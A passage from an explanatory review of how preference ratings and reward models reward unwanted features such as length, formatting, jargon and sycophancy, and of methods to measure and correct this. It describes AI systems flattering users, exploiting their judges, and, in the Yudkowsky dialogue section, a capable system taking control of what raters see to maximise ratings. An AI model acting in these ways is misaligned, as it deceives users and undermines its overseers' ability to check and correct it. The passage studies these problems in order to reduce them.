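The other large part of the data used GPT-4.1 to choose between responses from 23 models. Training on this part alone produced less than half of the full dataset's effect, perhaps because the chosen responses, which came from a variety of models, are less sycophantic on average than those from one very sycophantic model. In a different training pipeline, Tülu 3, the original DPO data slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophancy.

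Reading the pairs for flattery would not have revealed this problem. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspect examples, chosen by a method that had worked for other behaviours, made little difference. The tendency seems to come from slight differences spread over the whole dataset. Because the preferences came from a choice of models and an AI judge, the study does not show how often human ratings have the same effect. It does show that an unwanted feature can affect training without being visible in any single comparison.

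### Whether biased ratings are lethal

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that systematic errors in human ratings would be fatal to people if a powerful enough system optimised for those ratings. The best prediction of the ratings must include the raters' errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would therefore predict where people overrate an outcome, and one that maximised the ratings would pursue those outcomes.

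His argument does not depend on any mistake in training, because the rater's divergence would remain even if the model's divergence were zero.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about this argument, begins with a doubter asking why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic, when we might lose some value where the ratings are wrong and keep the rest. The other participant, who defends Yudkowsky's conclusion, agrees that errors are acceptable if they are small everywhere, but says the danger comes from ratings that are roughly right in familiar cases and wildly wrong elsewhere.

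If a reward model's error is never more than ε for any possible outcome, the outcome it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This bound is useless if the error can grow without limit. For example, a reward model that adds 0.4 for each unit of worthless padding is off by 0.4 for an answer with one unit, but by 40 for an answer with a hundred.

One of the defender's everyday examples of a large rating error is a theme park visitor who spends 95% of the day in queues but remembers them as 30% of it. A system that maximised remembered enjoyment might therefore fill a person's time with queues and a few memorable rides. The defender concedes that this would be a bad life, though it would not kill the person.

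A trillion ratings with the same systematic error would still teach an AI the error, so collecting more examples doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main point. The doubter answers only the worry about gaps in the data, by suggesting that a large and varied enough set of examples might leave no important feature undetermined. For instance, a trillion examples of happy people might teach an AI what happiness is well enough for it to make sensible choices in unfamiliar situations.

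The defender replies that learning a concept differs from pursuing it. An AI may understand happiness well and still aim for high ratings, because those are what training rewarded. A very capable system could get the highest ratings by taking control of what the raters see. The doubter answers that many good outcomes also earn high ratings, so training might produce a mixture of motives. Any concern for what is actually good would give the system a reason not to seize control.

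A more optimistic reply is that although the AI will learn people's biases, it might still be safe enough to give them time to work out what they really value. It would pursue their stated preferences, errors included, and most people's stated preferences include staying alive and in charge. This would require the AI to apply those preferences to the real outcome, rather than to the outcome as a deceived rater would see it.

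The studies of trained models support part of Yudkowsky's argument. Wen and colleagues' models became better at exploiting the limits of their judges, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a model that won approval at users' expense. In both cases people could still discover the problem by checking the work or using the product for longer, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. Yudkowsky's lethal scenario requires a system capable enough to act in situations where ratings are badly wrong and to stop people from finding out. It also requires the pursuit of ratings to outweigh whatever good motives training has produced, and none of these studies compared the two.

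## How the divergence is measured

To find out how much an answer's length or tone contributes to a reward or a vote, researchers have to see how the reward or vote changes when that feature changes. The easiest way is to label the features of existing answers and run a regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the reward when the other labelled features stay the same.

### Regression on labelled features

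*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) compared two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier version was trained on three datasets for tasks such as summarising, and the later one was also trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each text in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features were present. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, which the dataset is meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were spoiler features, which a reward model might learn by accident.

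The regression had the form

reward = baseline for the prompt + β₁ · feature₁ + β₂ · feature₂ + … + error,

where each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if it does not. The baseline ensures that the regression compares two answers to the same prompt. Revel and colleagues call each β a feature imprint. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, so training on HH-RLHF turned a penalty into a reward. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, but eloquence still earned about 40% as much as harmlessness.

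Regression cannot reliably separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together, so Revel and colleagues followed standard practice and dropped any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation. The regression then assigns the reward for a dropped feature to the features that accompany it.

Their second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the human rejected. It was 43% for the earlier version of the model and 26% for the later one, which was trained on these same pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version agreed with the human but the later one did not.

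Even a perfect reward model would disagree with many individual clicks, so a resistance of 26% is not as high as it sounds. If the better answer in every pair had a reward 1 point higher and raters followed the Bradley-Terry model, they would pick the worse answer 27% of the time. A reward model with exactly the right rewards would have that same resistance.

Revel and colleagues also checked which answer GPT-4's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured. The labels matched the human's choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Perhaps the humans misjudged many of these pairs, or clicked carelessly because the answers were so similar. GPT-4's labels favoured neither answer in 73% of all pairs. But GPT-4 and the reward models may also share a weakness, such as mistaking eloquence for helpfulness. Revel and colleagues warn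 that using language models to check other language models can be circular, and that some labels changed when a different model assigned them.

### Finding features that nobody listed

A regression can only find features that someone thought to label. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features instead. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns to describe these differences. It has 32 features, and about four are active for any one pair.
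2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its activity.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes the chance that an answer wins, holding the difference in word count fixed.

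The first two steps use no votes. They identify the features that differ between the answers in a pair, which Movva and colleagues call a dataset's measurable preferences. If both answers always share a feature, votes can't show whether people like it, which is the problem of overlap again. For example, raters for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were given the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to write four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content. A developer can check which features differ before paying for any votes.

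The third step finds the expressed preferences, meaning the features that predict which answer wins. Movva and colleagues applied it to seven datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raised it by 19 points. Raters for HH-RLHF favored refusals, and going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so a single reward model may learn from both sets of raters.

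Movva and colleagues describe the Arena votes as misaligned because the refusals that raters voted against were often correct responses to toxic requests. These votes conflict with what the developer wants, but they may not diverge from the raters' own values. Someone who asks for toxic content and votes for the model that supplies it may be expressing exactly what they want.

On average, the features achieved about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, some raters had explained their choices in writing, and at least one of the active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. A match only modestly supports the features, because people can be wrong about their own reasons, as the students who watched the college instructor were.

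Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. They can therefore estimate how much formatting matters to Arena voters, but not whether it matters more than getting the facts right.

### Why these regressions do not show causes

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The raters were probably rejecting off-topic answers rather than environmentalism, especially since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. They might have welcomed the same advice in reply to a question about reducing waste.

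Suppose a reward model takes 2 points off film reviews with typos, and its scores don't otherwise depend on whether a review is positive. If 40% of negative reviews have typos but only 10% of positive ones do, positive reviews will score 0.6 points higher on average. A regression on positivity alone would then give positivity an effect of 0.6 points, when its true effect is zero. Adding typos to the regression would fix this, but the researcher would have to think of typos first, and any other missing feature could cause the same error.

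Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that their features may not cause people's choices, but that models can still learn from them. They tested whether models do by reversing the votes in the 1,000 Arena pairs where the anti-refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of test questions, where guessing would give 25%. One trained with those votes reversed picked it in 46.2%. This is good evidence that the original votes in those pairs made the reward model unsafe, but it doesn't show that the refusals themselves caused those votes, since a refusal may also be short, preachy or unhelpful.

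### Edited pairs

If two versions of an answer differ in only one feature, that feature must explain any difference in their rewards. Formatting comes closest to this ideal because an editor can remove bold type without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers with a formatting pattern, removed the pattern and compared the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half. A reward model called FsfairX chose it 95.5% of the time, but chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time.

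Zhang and colleagues also deliberately introduced a preference for lists. A reward model trained on data without lists chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the original data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The test can therefore detect a preference that came from a small part of the data.

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the right figure for an unbiased judge. That is reasonable when bold type serves no purpose, but a list of seven steps may be easier to follow than a paragraph. We need to know how much people prefer lists to decide whether a reward model rates them too highly.

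For each of five features (length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and produce a version of each answer with more of that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four open reward models and three general-purpose language models judged the same pairs.

Their two measures are easy to confuse:

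- Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge chooses the inflated version.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

Here is an invented example with ten pairs for each feature:

| | Jargon | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Model and people both choose the inflated version | 2 | 3 |
| Only the model chooses it | 3 | 2 |
| Only people choose it | 0 | 2 |
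| Neither chooses it | 5 | 3 |

For jargon, the model's skew is (2 + 3)/10 = 50%, the human skew is 2/10 = 20%, and miscalibration is 3/10 = 30%. For flattery, miscalibration is (2 + 2)/10 = 40% even though both skews are 50%, because the model favors flattery in different answers than people do.

Averaged over the features, models chose the inflated version in more than 60% of pairs, but this was not true of every feature. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, so they did not favour jargon overall but still chose it more often than people did. For sycophancy, the reward models and people each chose the flattering version about half the time, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. The general-purpose models chose the flattering version in roughly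 75% to 85% of pairs.

Miscalibration also depends on how often each judge chooses the inflated version. Reward models and people both chose the more structured answer about 89.5% of the time. Even unrelated choices made at those rates would have differed on only about 19% of pairs, so the actual figure of 12.6% is less impressive than it looks. For jargon, unrelated choices would have differed on about 49% of pairs and the actual figure was over 50%, so the reward models' choices were almost no help in predicting which version people would prefer.

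### Whether the raters are to blame

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly having more of a feature correlated with being chosen. On the edited pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On average, people slightly disliked the features that the reward model rewarded, so the model was not simply exaggerating their tastes.

This counts against the explanation that reward models score padding and jargon highly because people like them. The high scores more likely come from the training data, where these features appear alongside others. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, and answers with a list or similar structure beat answers without one 65.5% of the time. The raters may have chosen the answers with jargon because those answers were more expert or more complete. If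 so, the model diverges from the raters when it rewards the jargon itself.

The raters may still be partly responsible, however. Different people rated the training data, and they may have liked jargon more than those who judged the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also point out that isolating a feature makes it easier to notice. Someone who rejects padding when two answers say the same thing may still be impressed by it when the answers differ in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who overlooked errors in assertive answers, were judging ordinary answers, in which many features varied at once.

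For structure and flattery, people often chose the inflated version, but the study does not address whether they valued it. The vagueness results need particular caution because the researchers judged those 100 pairs themselves, after deciding that a preference for vague answers to scientific questions would be a flaw.

### Why editors rewrite twice

Most features are harder to edit on their own than bold type. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' illustrations of length, the short version says that regular exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. The longer version adds that aerobic exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone. If a person or reward model chose the longer version, the choice might reflect a preference for length or for the added information about how long to exercise.

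Language models also make unrequested corrections when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, even when told to change only the sentiment. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of these corrections as well as that of the feature. To address this, they rewrite the rewrite to restore the feature, then compare the two rewritten versions. Both have had the same corrections, so the effect of those corrections should cancel out.

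They tested this with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The rewards for one review were:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0. Across the test, the error from a single rewrite grew as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

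They prove that the method is right on average under two conditions. The first is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Fixing typos meets this condition, because GPT-4o fixes them whether it is adding or removing the vowel. Rewrites that change an answer's length often violate it. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each fact and nothing for length, and an editor adds two facts when it lengthens an answer and removes two when it shortens one. The long rewrite will then have two more facts than the short one, and the method's estimate for length will be 2 points instead of 0. A third or fourth rewrite would not help, because the number of facts would change with the length every time.

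The second condition is that the accidental changes add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. This condition fails for the reader who values detail in correct answers but not in wrong ones. Suppose that a reward model has learned this reader's values exactly, and that the editor corrects any false statements while rewriting. Both rewrites of a wrong answer will then be correct, so the method will estimate that detail adds 2 points, even though it took away 2 points in the original answers.

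Reber and colleagues say that these conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and that people have to judge the quality of the rewrites by reading them. A developer also has to decide which average effect is relevant, because removing a feature from answers that have it can have a different effect from adding it to answers that don't. To find out whether a policy could raise its reward by padding short answers, the developer needs the effect of adding length.

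Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models with double rewriting than with a plain comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting and still found too strong a preference for length, but the two results can both be right. Reward models that choose the longer version 60% of the time have only a mild preference for length, and most of the gap between models and people arises because people choose it only 34% of the time.

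### Testing correctness and style together

The methods so far measure how much an accompanying feature matters, but not whether the wanted quality still gets the weight it should. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies both. It has about 1,330 prompts on general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt comes with a good and a bad answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. For the general knowledge prompts, the bad answer is a copy of the good one with factual errors added, and people checked that the errors were there.

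A reward model scores all six texts, which allows nine comparisons between a good answer and a bad one:

| | Bad, concise | Bad, detailed | Bad, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Good, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Good, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the normal comparisons, the two answers differ in correctness but not in style, so these comparisons directly apply the standard for tracking a value. The hard comparisons are like the drug-dose example, where the wrong answer has the more appealing style.

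In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the gap between the first two scores.

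Among nearly 40 reward models, one of the best averaged 70.1% over all nine comparisons. On the hard comparisons, leading models scored 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These scores are from October 2024, so they are weak evidence about the newest reward models. *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses the design, with the same six texts and three kinds of accuracy.

A low score on the normal comparisons is clearly a fault, but a low score on the hard ones may not be. For the general questions, the concise answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the detailed ones at least 350. A reader might reasonably prefer a long answer with one small error to a correct summary that omits most of what they wanted to know. Summarising can also remove the error from a bad answer, which is then still labelled as wrong. Like any fixed set of answers for checking a reward model, RM-Bench cannot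 cover everything that a policy may write once it is training against that model.

### Rankings that adjust for style

Language models are often ranked by how often a judge prefers their answers, and these rankings reward style as well. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted the formula

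P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ · length term + instruction term)

to the judge's existing choices. The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off when the difference is large, and φ is how much it matters for that model. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero then gives the length-controlled win rate.

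Dubois and colleagues checked the result by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model | Ordinary win rate (concise, standard, verbose) | Length-controlled win rate (concise, standard, verbose) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 15.8%, 23.2% | 21.6%, 30.2%, 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |

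Under the ordinary score, a developer could gain 14 points for GPT-4 Turbo just by asking for more detail. After the adjustment, the gain is 1.6 points. The concise version still loses 8 points, perhaps because it left out some useful content.

The adjustment creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut off a model's answers wherever they were likely to be bad, so that the short answers were always the bad ones. The regression might then attribute the losses to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model first when both explanations fit equally well.

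The same confusion can lower the score of a model whose longer answers are more useful. Suppose a model matches the baseline on half the instructions and wins 50% of those comparisons. On the other half, it adds a warning that users need, which makes its answers longer, and it wins 70%. Its ordinary win rate is 60%. Because it does better only when its answers are longer, the regression attributes the whole advantage to length. If we ignore the penalty on φ and differences between instructions, the length-controlled win rate is 50%, so the model gets no credit for the warnings.

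Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, a way for a model to influence the judge's choice without being better. This is right for padding, but when a complete answer cannot be shorter, a win rate at equal length describes an answer that nobody could write. The regression can't distinguish padding from needed length because it receives only the lengths. Pairs of answers edited to differ in length could help, if one set added only padding and another added only needed information.

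The length adjustment seems to have removed more error than information about quality. It raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters may also favour length too much, so the higher correlation shows that the adjusted ranking is closer to human votes, which may still differ from what the voters value. Zhang and colleagues report that winning answers were 20% longer than losing ones in Arena votes and 36% longer in GPT-4's AlpacaEval judgements, so the adjustment may mostly be correcting the part of GPT-4's preference for length that people don't share.

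Chatbot Arena adjusts for length and Markdown formatting with a method called style control. It adds the differences in these features to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a model's score estimates how it would do against an opponent with the same style. This method has the same weakness as length control. If better models use more headings because their answers contain more worth organising, some of their quality will count as style.

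The choice of what to adjust for can also change a ranking substantially. Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena ranking after reversing votes against refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even contest into one it would win about 66% of the time, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The original votes are the better guide to which model Arena users like best, but a developer who wants a safe model has reason to prefer the revised ranking.

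## Collecting feedback that separates the features

Regressions and edited pairs can show what a feature contributed to ratings that people have already given. A developer who is still collecting ratings can also ask raters to give more than one verdict on each answer, or to compare answers chosen so that the wanted quality varies separately from the features that usually accompany it.

### Asking for more than one verdict

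For the drug question, the developer might ask raters to score correctness, clarity and tone separately. Raters could also write a sentence explaining their choice, or mark the passage that contains an error so that the complaint applies only to the dose. The developer can give raters a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one, so they know in advance what to look at.

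Each of these, like a reminder, helps a rater who would otherwise answer an easier question, but does little for one who believes the wrong dose is right. That rater will give answer B full marks for correctness, leave the dose unmarked and explain that B was more accurate. Written reasons can also be sincere but wrong, as when the students who watched the cold instructor said his accent had made them dislike him.

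To train a model, the developer usually has to turn the separate scores back into one number. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sₖ is the score for attribute k and wₖ is its weight. The developer can set the weights by hand, or fit them to the raters' overall choices by using the score differences in the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitted weights reflect whatever influenced the overall choices. For example, if raters give extra credit for confidence when they choose between whole answers, the confidence score will get a positive weight, though the developer can now see and change that weight.

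Changing the weight may not be enough, because a halo effect can let raters' impression of one attribute influence their score for another. Suppose raters score tone accurately, but their correctness score is the true correctness plus 0.4 for each unit of confident tone. If a developer who cares only about correctness gives that score a weight of 1 and the tone score a weight of 0, the reward still rises by 0.4 with each unit of tone. A weight of −0.4 on tone would cancel the halo, but the developer could find that number only by comparing the raters' correctness scores with an expert's assessment of the same answers.

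Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked each type of error separately, but other features of the answers still influenced their marks. They reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers and more in irrelevant ones. Giving each attribute to a different rater would probably not help much, since every rater would still read the whole answer. Hiding some of the features may work better. For example, one person could copy out the dose and its conditions for a pharmacist to check without seeing the original wording. Clarity and tact are harder to isolate this way because they depend on the wording.

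### A rubric with fitted weights

Scoring every attribute by hand takes more work as the list grows. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used language models as judges instead. They started from Anthropic's published constitution, a long statement of how its Claude models should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into rubric items, which the researchers revised over several passes until they had 329.

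Each item had to describe a single behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it. Overly harsh and overly soft feedback therefore became two items. On a single scale from soft to harsh, the best feedback would be in the middle, and a fixed weight can't reward the middle of a scale.

A single response is not enough to identify sycophancy, because a model may agree with a user who is right. For this item, the judge compared the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored whether the substance had changed.

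Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of responses on the 89 items most relevant to the experiments. Each model also ranked the same responses using the constitution, and the researchers fitted the weights that best predicted its rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

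Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy means that, when two responses had the same scores on the other items, the ranking tended to favour the more sycophantic one. Gemma may have rewarded agreement, or the sycophancy score may have reflected something the other items didn't measure, such as encouragement. Because Gemma produced both the scores and the rankings, a halo effect could also have influenced both. No people rated these responses, so the result concerns AI judges, but it shows that written principles don't guarantee ratings that follow them.

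Gaebler and colleagues corrected the weight by adding a penalty on sycophancy. They trained three models to imitate the response to each prompt that scored highest under the new reward. Then they asked the models to rate a text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, even for arguments, a kind of text left out of the training. Some of the difference remained, which the researchers attribute partly to imprecise scoring by the judge.

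As a wider safeguard, they also fitted weights under a sign constraint, so that desirable behaviours could not get negative weights and undesirable ones could not get positive weights. They left two items about political argument unconstrained. The results were similar. The constraint rules out a positive weight on sycophancy but allows a weight of zero, and other items that accompany sycophancy may still pick up some of the credit. It can also block a needed correction. In the halo example, the right weight on confident tone was −0.4, which the constraint would forbid if the developer had listed confidence as desirable.

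Leaving a feature out of the rubric can also keep out a bias. The researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed most of this bias on to the models trained with them, while the rubric-based ones passed on little. The rubric had an item for treating comparable people differently, but none for which gender a response favoured, so no weight could directly reward the stereotype. A desirable quality missing from the rubric would be just as hard to reward.

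Features can remain linked even when each has its own weight. On prompts where the more helpful response was less safe, a higher weight on fulfilling requests made the trained models both more helpful and more harmful. The experiments also only involved choosing among existing responses. A policy trained directly against the judges would have more opportunity to find responses that get undeserved high scores.

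### Training raters to use the assumed rule

Another approach keeps the rating as a single choice but changes how people reach it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare two short stretches of driving from a simple game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal.

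People can compare two stretches of behavior by partial return, the points scored within each stretch, or by regret, how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. A vehicle that drives away from the goal to collect a coin may do better on partial return and worse on regret, so two people who both want the vehicle to score well can make opposite choices. The paper gives the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing, although buying the ticket was a mistake.

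An algorithm that assumes people judge by partial return will produce wrong conclusions when they judge by regret. The researchers tried to get people to judge by partial return, as the algorithm assumes. They first taught every participant the point values, so they knew what participants were supposed to value and could study how those values affected their choices.

The first intervention showed people each stretch's partial return or regret. In groups of about 40 people, this moved choices towards whichever measure was shown. A developer could not use this method in practice, because calculating either measure requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn.

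The second intervention taught people to calculate one of the measures themselves. With ten people per group, it also moved choices towards the measure they were taught (p < 0.01). When people learned the method in one game and then rated another, those taught partial return still used it more than untrained people, but training in regret made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. Untrained people's choices also already matched regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

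The third and easiest intervention changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05), with nine people per group. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift choices towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, a question designed to encourage a third measure significantly shifted choices towards regret instead. Rewording the question can change people's choices, but the effect is hard to predict.

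Most of the interventions also led to better learned rewards, but training people to use partial return in the original game did not. Their choices followed the assumed model more closely, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from them than from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from partial returns. Ratings can therefore fit a model well and still leave the underlying values unclear.

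For language models, this kind of training could help a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "direct", but it can't give a lay rater of medical answers the knowledge to judge which dose is right. Participants in the driving game did not have this problem because they knew the value of everything they saw.

The study also changed which quantity people compared, but did not try to change how strongly their choices responded to its size. A mismatch in the strength of that response led DPO to reward length even with hypothetical raters who ignored length. Training might make such raters more decisive when the difference is large, but these experiments did not test that.

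### Pairs built to pull the features apart

A developer can also add response pairs with the combinations of features that ordinary data lack, without changing what raters do. These pairs are easy to specify for length. Some would have the same content but different lengths, and neither response should win. Others would have the same length but different content, and the response with better content should win.

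Kim, Oh and Lee use counterfactual pairs to reduce length bias. Moya and colleagues consider this work among the most similar to their own method, and note that it keeps many of the added pairs even after filtering, so training takes more computation. The approach requires a developer to know that length is the problem.

Robust reward model training (RRM) tries to reduce the influence of irrelevant features without requiring anyone to identify them first. It adds neutral pairs, made of responses that were not written for the prompt, and labels them as ties. For example, a soup recipe and a poem about autumn are equally useless to someone asking about a drug dose, so neither should score higher for being longer, more confident or better formatted.

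Researchers led by Google DeepMind extended this idea in a method called CROME. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe the following steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites a good answer to make it worse on one attribute, or a weaker answer to make it better, while trying to change little else. The better version wins.
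3. The researchers take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and place them under an unrelated question. These pairs count as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on them together with the original data.

The wins use the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The ties use

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where m is the difference between the two rewards. This loss is smallest when m is 0, so it pushes the two rewards together.

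The third step fixes a weakness in the second. When a language model makes an answer less complete, it usually makes it shorter too, so the edited pair still trains the reward model to favor longer answers. The third step pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question. Neither one answers it, so they tie, and the reward model gets an example in which the longer answer isn't preferred.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed set of test comparisons, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. "Ordinary" is a reward model trained only on the original pairs.

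| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, CROME's average was between 1.1 and 5.5 points higher than RRM's. CROME did better on safety in all six cases but worse on hard chat questions in three. Training on deliberately degraded answers may therefore help more with safety than with recognizing subtle differences between chat answers.

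Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on reWordBench, which paraphrases answers or adds irrelevant text, code and punctuation without changing their meaning. The version of CROME that compares two answers directly lost 19.8% of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%, so both remained sensitive to changes that should not matter. When each reward model selected the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred CROME's selection 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a check of the content would be, because GPT-4's judgments also depend on style, as its strong preference for bold type showed.

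A reward model could satisfy every tie under unrelated questions by giving all off-topic answers the same low score, and still reward length in on-topic answers. The experiments hint that this matters. In one variant, a language model rewrote the losing answer with the winner's content but in its original style, and the pair then counted as a tie under the original question. This variant did best on reWordBench, although ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

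The method also depends on which attributes the language model lists. If the list includes "detail", CROME will produce thousands of pairs in which the more detailed answer is preferred, even for the reader who is better off without detail when an answer is wrong.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues use ties without adding a second loss. A tie is a pair of responses to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in their accompaniments. The developer picks the winner of each tie at random, mixes the ties with ordinary pairs, and trains on all of them with standard DPO.

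Labelling ties at random penalises a reward model for preferring either response, because a wrong guess adds more to the loss than a right guess removes. Suppose the model scores the longer response in a tie higher by 2. The loss is 0.13 if the longer response wins the coin toss and 2.13 if it loses, for an average of 1.13. A model that scored the two responses equally would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

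Averaged over both outcomes of the toss, this is the same tie loss that CROME uses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues give its gradient for a policy that scores responses by a weighted sum of features:

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

The vector d lists how much the two responses differ in each feature, and m is again the gap between their rewards. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when m is 0. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

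If the responses match in every wanted feature, those entries of d are 0, so the tie doesn't directly change their weights. If the responses differ in length by 3 units, the entry for length is 3, and the tie pushes the weight on length towards the value that makes the score gap 0. The push is about seven and a half times as strong at a gap of 2 as at a gap of 0.2, and it stops at a gap of 0, so ties don't turn a positive weight on length into a negative one.

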